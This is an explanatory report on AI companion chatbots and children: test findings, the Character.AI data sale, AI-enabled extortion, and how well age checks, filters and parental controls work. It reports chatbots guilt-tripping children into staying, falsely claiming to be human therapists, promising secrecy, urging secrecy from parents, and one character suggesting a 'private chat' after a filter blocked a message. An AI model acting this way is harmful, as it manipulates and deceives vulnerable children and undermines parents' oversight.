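De Freitas and colleagues could not establish why the apps produced these replies. A developer may have written instructions to keep users talking, or trained the model on the conversations that lasted longest. The model may also have imitated the way characters part in romantic fiction. In that case, the behaviour would be unintended at first, but a company that learned of it and left it in place would be choosing to keep it. Flourish's results suggest that companies can avoid these replies.

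### Tests with children's accounts and AI toys

Evidence from accounts registered to minors comes mainly from campaigners. ParentsTogether Action, a parents' advocacy group, worked with another campaign group, the Heat Initiative, on *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). Adult testers posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15 on Character.AI and told each chatbot the child's age. In 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters, they counted 669 harmful replies, of which they classed 173 as emotional manipulation and 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation.

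Chatbot characters demanded more time with the child, said they had felt abandoned, or encouraged the child to keep secrets from parents. One character promised a lonely 14-year-old that she would always be there for him. When he suggested taking his phone into school so they could talk at lunch, she explained how to hide it.

These counts don't show how often ordinary children had such conversations. The testers chose the characters, dropped 24 of the 50 after a first conversation because those characters were less inventive or curious, and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. But the testers didn't have to provoke the messages meant to bring them back. Many characters sent notifications when testers took breaks, and one tester's account received several emails after she stopped replying. Other users write many of Character.AI's personas, but the company's software sends the notifications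 and emails, which makes it hard for the company to blame a persona's author for them.

The tests took place before Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s, a change Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. But a child who gets past the age checks may still encounter the adult version.

AI toys bring similar technology to much younger children. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of a few talking toys. Some toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave, and parental controls were limited or missing. One teddy bear discussed sexual subjects at length, and its maker temporarily stopped selling it.

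These toys are too few to represent the whole market, and nobody has measured whether a toy that acts dismayed keeps a child playing longer. The tactic is still concerning because a 4-year-old can't read a notice that the toy is a machine and may well believe that it is sad. A toy company could remove the tactic at little cost by having the toy say a cheerful goodbye.

### Deception that nobody planned

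A chatbot can also deceive a child by staying in character. On Character.AI, a character called "Autism Therapist" told a tester posing as a 13-year-old that it was a real person with years of training and a degree in economics. Another character, described as a therapist for lesbians, said it was a human volunteer named Charlotte.

Probably nobody at the company wrote these lines. A therapist asked whether she is real would normally say yes, so a chatbot playing one is likely to do the same. The answer can still be dangerous, because a child may follow advice from someone they believe is qualified. Under American consumer protection law, a company's claim can be deceptive even if nobody intended to deceive. Children often ask this question, so companies can foresee it and train a chatbot to drop its persona in response.

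Promises of secrecy can mislead children in the same way. If a 12-year-old tells a companion chatbot about her father's drinking and asks it not to tell anyone, it is likely to reply "Your secret is safe with me", because that is what friends say in stories. The model doesn't look up the company's privacy policy, unless a developer has included the policy in its instructions. But the company may store the conversation, let its staff review it, or share it with other businesses. In the ParentsTogether Action tests, one character urged a 12-year-old persona to move to a "private chat" after a filter blocked a message, although the chat was already private.

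A child who did read the privacy policy might not learn much more. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compared the policies of 20 chatbots with the data that their websites actually sent to other companies. Eight policies described kinds of recipients without naming the ones the researchers observed. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but omitted Microsoft Clarity, a tool for analysing how people use a website, which received readable text from users' conversations. Unlike a chatbot's invented promise, these policies were written by people, who could have checked them. The study covered chatbots in general and did not look at children's accounts.

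Companies could reduce the problem by having the chatbot give a fixed, accurate answer to questions about privacy. For a young child, it might be enough to say that the company keeps what she writes and that other people may be able to read it.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Children's private conversations with a chatbot can be put up for sale when the company that runs it fails. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and began to sell its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The platform it put up for sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million held by registered minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

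In the chats, users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists and doctors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The files also included users' profiles and internet addresses, and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. Anyone who obtained the files could learn what a teenager had confided and, in many cases, who the teenager was.

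The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to stop the sale. They pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Under the proposed contract, the buyer would not have to follow that policy or delete a user's data on request. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, objected that nothing would stop the buyer from "selling it again" (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The deal also depended on a court order to move the chats without users' further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

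A bankruptcy court tries to raise money for the people a company owes, and customer data may be among the few valuable things left. Under American law, if a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data, the court can approve a sale that breaks the policy only after appointing a privacy ombudsman and holding a hearing, and only if nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the plan illegal under both federal and state law, which mattered because of this last condition.

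On 2 December Character.AI named a winning bidder and said it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or the associated data. According to its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the platform, including its brand, apps and AI models. The buyer was formed in November with backing from the investment firm Octave Advisors. Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer, and said adults' chats would move so that adults could keep using their accounts. The court planned to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

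Excluding minors improves on the original plan but leaves gaps. ParentsTogether Action found in August 2025 that Character.AI did not verify ages, so some children will have registered as adults, and their chats could go to the buyer. The buyer may also receive the chats of someone who confided in a chatbot at 15 and has since turned 18. The company's announcement also leaves open whether it will delete the chats it doesn't transfer.

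Children's chats can also become public without being sold. In January 2026, security researchers found that the toy company Bondu had left about 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations with its AI toy open to anyone with a Google account. The company closed the gap after the researchers reported it.

The surest way to keep children's chats from being sold or stolen is to delete them early. Rules that stop a chatbot from remembering earlier conversations don't guarantee deletion, since a company can switch off the memory and still keep the transcripts. However, early deletion can remove records that families rely on when they sue over a child's death, and that researchers would need to measure harm. A law could address both concerns by requiring deletion after a fixed period, with exceptions for serious incidents and for families who ask for a copy.

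### Criminals who use AI against children

Extortion with fake images is the best-documented way criminals use AI against minors. In June 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were turning ordinary photos from social media into explicit fakes and threatening to circulate them, and that the victims included children. Earlier schemes usually required the criminal to persuade a child to send a real explicit image, but AI allows criminals to target children who have never sent one.

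A 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide in February 2025 after someone demanded $3,000 to keep an AI-generated nude image of him private, according to his parents.

Official counts give only a rough idea of how common this is. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of online child exploitation in the United States, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images while screening data for training AI. Those reports don't show that someone used AI against a child, so the jump in 2025 doesn't mean that such crimes rose as sharply.

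The center's count of reports of sexual extortion for money, which is more relevant here, rose from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025. These figures don't separate cases that involved AI from those that used real images or a false identity, so they don't show how much of the increase AI caused.

Voice-cloning fraud more often uses a child's voice to deceive relatives than it targets the child. A criminal copies the voice from a recording and calls a relative, claiming that there has been an accident or a kidnapping. An Arizona mother told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in 2023 that she had heard what sounded exactly like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing on the phone while a man demanded a ransom. She had not paid when she learned that her daughter was safe. There is no reliable national count of such calls, partly because victims seldom have a recording that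 an expert could examine.

Few documented cases involve a child who lost money because a criminal used a chatbot to deceive them. Some cases surely go unrecorded, since an embarrassed child may tell nobody and a police report may not mention AI. Children also have less money to steal than adults. For now, a child is probably more likely to lose money through legal purchases in a companion app than through chatbot fraud.

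Rules for companion chatbots will do little about these crimes, because a criminal can use an image generator or voice-cloning tool that the child never sees. Governments can act against the tools, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner did with a "nudify" service, and can require platforms to remove fake images quickly. Families can protect themselves against a cloned voice by hanging up and calling the child's number. A child is best protected against extortion if she already knows that she can tell an adult without being punished, even if the image is real.

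## Do age checks, parental controls and filters protect children?

A ban on companion chatbots for children only works if companies can tell who is a child, and leaving the choice to parents only works if they use the controls. Saha and colleagues counted 52 safeguards in their October 2026 review, of which researchers had evaluated only 13. They had built another 14 without testing them, designed one and proposed the other 24.

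The evaluations often measured technical performance, such as how accurately a program classified messages, rather than whether children came to less harm. A filter could catch nine in ten risky messages and still protect nobody if the chatbot's substitute reply is useless or the child moves to another app. None of the studies tested a safeguard after users had had time to adapt to it. The review covers only English-language papers from eight computing venues, so it leaves out most clinical research and companies' private tests. Many of its studies concern classroom software or smart speakers rather than chatbots.

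### Age checks

In KORA's tests, all 32 models gave safer answers when told that the user was a child. Companies have four main ways of finding out whether a user is a child, known collectively as age assurance.

The strictest age check uses an identity document. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the date of birth and compares the photo with a selfie. This can show that someone is an adult, but if a user has no document, it can't show whether they are a child or an adult.

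Facial age estimation needs only a selfie. A model trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates how old the user is. An error of two years can let a 17-year-old pass as an adult, though it hardly matters for a 45-year-old. A company can require users to look well over 18, which keeps out more minors but also forces more young adults to prove their age with a document.

California's Adam's Law relies mainly on a third method, in which a device's operating system sends apps the user's age bracket. The bracket is only as accurate as the age entered at set-up, and it can be wrong when a family shares a device.

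OpenAI uses the fourth method, prediction from behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model considers how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age the person gave. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. If the model estimates that a user may be under 18, or is unsure, ChatGPT switches on its protections for teenagers. Adults can remove these protections by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and passes on only an age estimate or date of birth.

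Most users never have to show a document under this system, but it may be slow to identify a child. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts that listed an adult's age. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that the chatbot's replies referred to this age but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

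A system that relies on account history has difficulty judging new accounts run by adults, so this test doesn't establish its error rate. But a company shouldn't need a statistical model to act when a user repeatedly says she is 13.

The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time and that about 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so roughly one in ten is a minor.

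The number of mistakes depends on the error rates and on how many users are minors. The table shows three invented services with a million users each. All three miss 12% of minors and wrongly restrict 5% of adults (the 5% is also invented).

| Service | Minors among users | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults as a share of everyone restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace chatbot | 20,000 (2%) | 2,400 | 49,000 | 74% |
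| General-purpose chatbot | 100,000 (10%) | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| Companion app | 400,000 (40%) | 48,000 | 30,000 | 8% |

Most of the people the same check restricts are therefore adults on the workplace chatbot and minors on the companion app. If the general-purpose chatbot had a billion users, the check would miss 12 million minors and restrict 45 million adults. ChatGPT should miss fewer minors than this if many teenagers give their true age when they sign up, since OpenAI then applies the protections without having to predict their age.

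A company can also make the check stricter. If the general-purpose chatbot in the table halved the share of minors it missed to 6% but tripled the share of adults it restricted to 15%, it would miss 6,000 minors instead of 12,000 and restrict 135,000 adults instead of 45,000. Each of those adults would have to accept the children's version or give up some privacy, which is the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to age checks.

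Companies probably hear more about adults mistaken for teenagers than about teenagers mistaken for adults. Adults complained when ChatGPT put them in the teenage version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, but a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has little reason to complain. Regulators should therefore ask companies to publish both error rates.

### Filters

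A filter is usually a separate model that reads what the user and the chatbot write and labels it safe or unsafe. The company can then block a reply, replace it or send an alert. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five existing filters on 2,921 short exchanges between young people and chatbots, 1,852 of which human reviewers had judged risky. Where possible, they tested each filter twice, first with its own list of risks and then with one specific to young people. They also trained a new filter, YouthSafe, on similar exchanges.

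| Filter | Risky exchanges caught with its own list | Caught with the youth list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | Not tested |
| LLaMA Guard 3 (Meta) | 8% | 8% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 23% | Not tested |
| WildGuard | 35% | 44% |
| Aegis | 45% | 66% |
| YouthSafe | Not applicable | 89% |

The best existing filter therefore missed about one in three risky exchanges, and more than half when it used its own list. All five filters did badly on manipulation, poor advice, privacy and harm to children's development.

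These results make the older filters look somewhat worse than they are. Their developers built them to catch content such as hate speech and explicit violence, while the youth list includes a chatbot giving relationship advice, which is often harmless. Nearly three-quarters of the test exchanges were synthetic, and the real ones came from only 15 people aged 13 to 21. YouthSafe also had an advantage because it trained on the same kind of material as the test.

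Even YouthSafe would raise many false alarms. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 21% of the safe exchanges in the test. Most of the test exchanges were risky, but only 23% of those in the young people's real chats were. If the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 real exchanges would include 230 risky ones, and YouthSafe would catch about 204 of them. It would also flag about 161 of the 770 safe ones. About 44% of its alarms would therefore be false, and a parent who received them all would probably soon stop reading them.

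Filters can also do worse with real teenagers than in tests. Saha and colleagues describe a program for detecting sexual risk that was trained on conversations with adults posing as minors. It performed poorly on young people's private Instagram messages. Programs that look for crises have trouble with slang and exaggeration. A 14-year-old who writes that she is "literally dying" may mean that a joke was funny. In one study, giving the program richer context reduced both missed crises and false alarms but required much more computing power.

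A filter that judges one exchange at a time is also badly suited to detecting emotional dependence. "I missed you today" is harmless once, but it may be a warning sign if a boy writes it every night and has stopped seeing his friends. *What Parents Can See* notes that neither content filters nor age gates address this kind of dependence.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same tests before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play and, more often than before, encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

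Other crisis advice got worse. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource. Fowler reports that 23% of replies to these prompts named a hotline, down from 33%, and 58% referred the user to a specific health professional, down from 68%. Replies had become about half as long, which may be part of the reason. OpenAI could also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new protections did not necessarily cause the decline, though they did not prevent it.

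The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) says that the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates and that the institute keeps full editorial control.

### Parental controls

Most parental controls only let parents decide whether and when a child can use a chatbot. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. Google's Family Link can switch Gemini on or off, Apple and Microsoft let parents block AI features, and Amazon lets them limit time and content on its children's assistant. In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents switch off teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would pause teenagers'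 access to those characters while it built a new version.

Parents who link their OpenAI account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, switch off voice, image generation or saved memories, and stop the company from using the chats to improve its models, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. They can't read the chats, but OpenAI alerts them if its systems detect a serious risk, such as suicide or self-harm. It added alerts for eating disorders in August 2026.

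All this depends on parents linking their accounts to their children's. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) doesn't say how many have done so, but few had on Snapchat. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a Senate committee that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. ChatGPT's share may be higher, but even if one in five teenagers had a linked account and alerts caught two-thirds of the crises on those accounts, parents would learn of only about 13% of all crises.

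The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts with more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between a few minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it has since added this to its help pages. Some test accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, so the delay can explain only some of the missing alerts.

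Accounts that the institute had tested for weeks did produce alerts, but only four. Before the launch, one account sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource. Its linked parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, another account sent 251 such prompts and produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those subjects.

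The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one conversation is. Four alerts are too few to establish that, but enough to show that parents who receive no alert shouldn't assume nothing is wrong. The alerts also didn't show when the conversation took place, which makes it harder for parents to know how urgently to act.

A November 2025 test by the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, found weaknesses in age checks, slow enforcement of settings and exposure to risky content. TechRepublic notes that the test predates ChatGPT for Teens, so it doesn't show how well the current controls work.

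### What parents want and what they can see

Many parents want to influence what a chatbot says as well as when a child can use it. Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a dozen invented exchanges that seemed mostly harmless. In one, a child asked, "Can I climb on the roof to see the stars better?" Parents wanted the chatbot to find out what the child meant, explain any refusal, correct misunderstandings, use age-appropriate language and refer the child to a person when necessary. Most also wanted an alert when a child raised a sensitive subject.

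These were interviews about single exchanges, so they don't show whether such controls would help or whether parents would use them. Alerts could also do harm. In studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, children worried that a chatbot would pass on what they told it, and researchers feared that this could discourage them from seeking help. An alert about a suicide plan is easy to defend, but if a girl's every complaint about her mother set off an alert, she would probably stop confiding in the chatbot.

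Parents may also be looking for the wrong signs. *What Parents Can See* compared 139 posts from parenting forums on Reddit with 1,489 from teenage forums, all about young people's use of AI for company:

| Subject | Parenting forums | Teenage forums |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 19% | 31% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 5% | 27% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 47% | 6% |
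| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 16% | 19% |

The researchers attribute these differences to what parents can notice. Parents can easily spot explicit messages in a chat log or a child awake at two in the morning. But a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks ordinary, even if the child now has such conversations only with a chatbot. Parents described restricting use in 39% of their posts, monitoring it in 37%, and using the chatbot with their child in only 3%.

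The comparison is limited because some of the parents' posts concern young children, and because alarming discoveries often prompt parents to post on these forums. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that better monitoring tools would mostly show parents more of what they already notice. Parents usually have to ask to find out that their child relies on a chatbot for comfort. In a survey the researchers cite, only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months.

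### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI went further than filters or parental controls by withdrawing its main product, open-ended chat with its characters, from users under 18. It announced on 29 October 2025 that the ban would take effect by 25 November. Until then it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that limit gradually. They could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company said it would identify minors with its own age-prediction model and outside verification services, so the ban is subject to the same kinds of error as other age checks.

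Little public evidence shows where those teenagers went. Saha and colleagues warn that abrupt restrictions may push users to other systems, but they did not measure whether this happens. Character.AI was the service that teenagers on Reddit named most often in *What Parents Can See*, but the study combines posts from January 2023 to July 2026, so it can't show whether teenagers moved elsewhere after the ban.

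Whether the ban protected them depends largely on what they did instead. A teenager who switched to ChatGPT might get better help in a crisis, since general-purpose chatbots did much better than companion chatbots in Brewster and colleagues' tests. One who switched to a smaller companion app might be worse off, because Australia's regulator found that some of these had no moderators. Others may have just stopped, like the teenagers on Reddit who lost interest when new filters made Character.AI dull.

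Pew surveyed teenagers just before the ban, so repeating the survey could help to answer this question. It would show whether the share of teenagers using Character.AI had fallen and whether use of other chatbots for company had risen. Researchers would have to follow the same teenagers over time to learn what happened to individuals.

### Break reminders

Companies also rely on break reminders, which California's SB 243 made compulsory for minors. OpenAI says teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT now see these reminders more often, but its launch statement for ChatGPT for Teens reports no test of whether they then take a break. Saha and colleagues found proposals for similar measures, such as natural stopping points and encouragement to reconnect with people, but no evaluation long enough to show that any reduced attachment.

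The closest evidence concerns ChatGPT's homework reminders, which suggest a tutoring mode when a student seems to want a finished assignment. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, the reminder appeared in 91% of 80 attempts with the tutoring mode switched off. ChatGPT still completed the assignment every time, compared with about 80% before the launch. The testers were trying to get the work done, so the tests don't show how many real students would accept the suggestion.

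A company could test break reminders quite easily by showing them to a randomly chosen half of its teenage users for a few months. It should compare the two groups' total weekly use and late-night use, because a teenager who closes the app at a reminder may open it again ten minutes later. It should also report results separately for the heaviest users, whom the reminders are meant to help.
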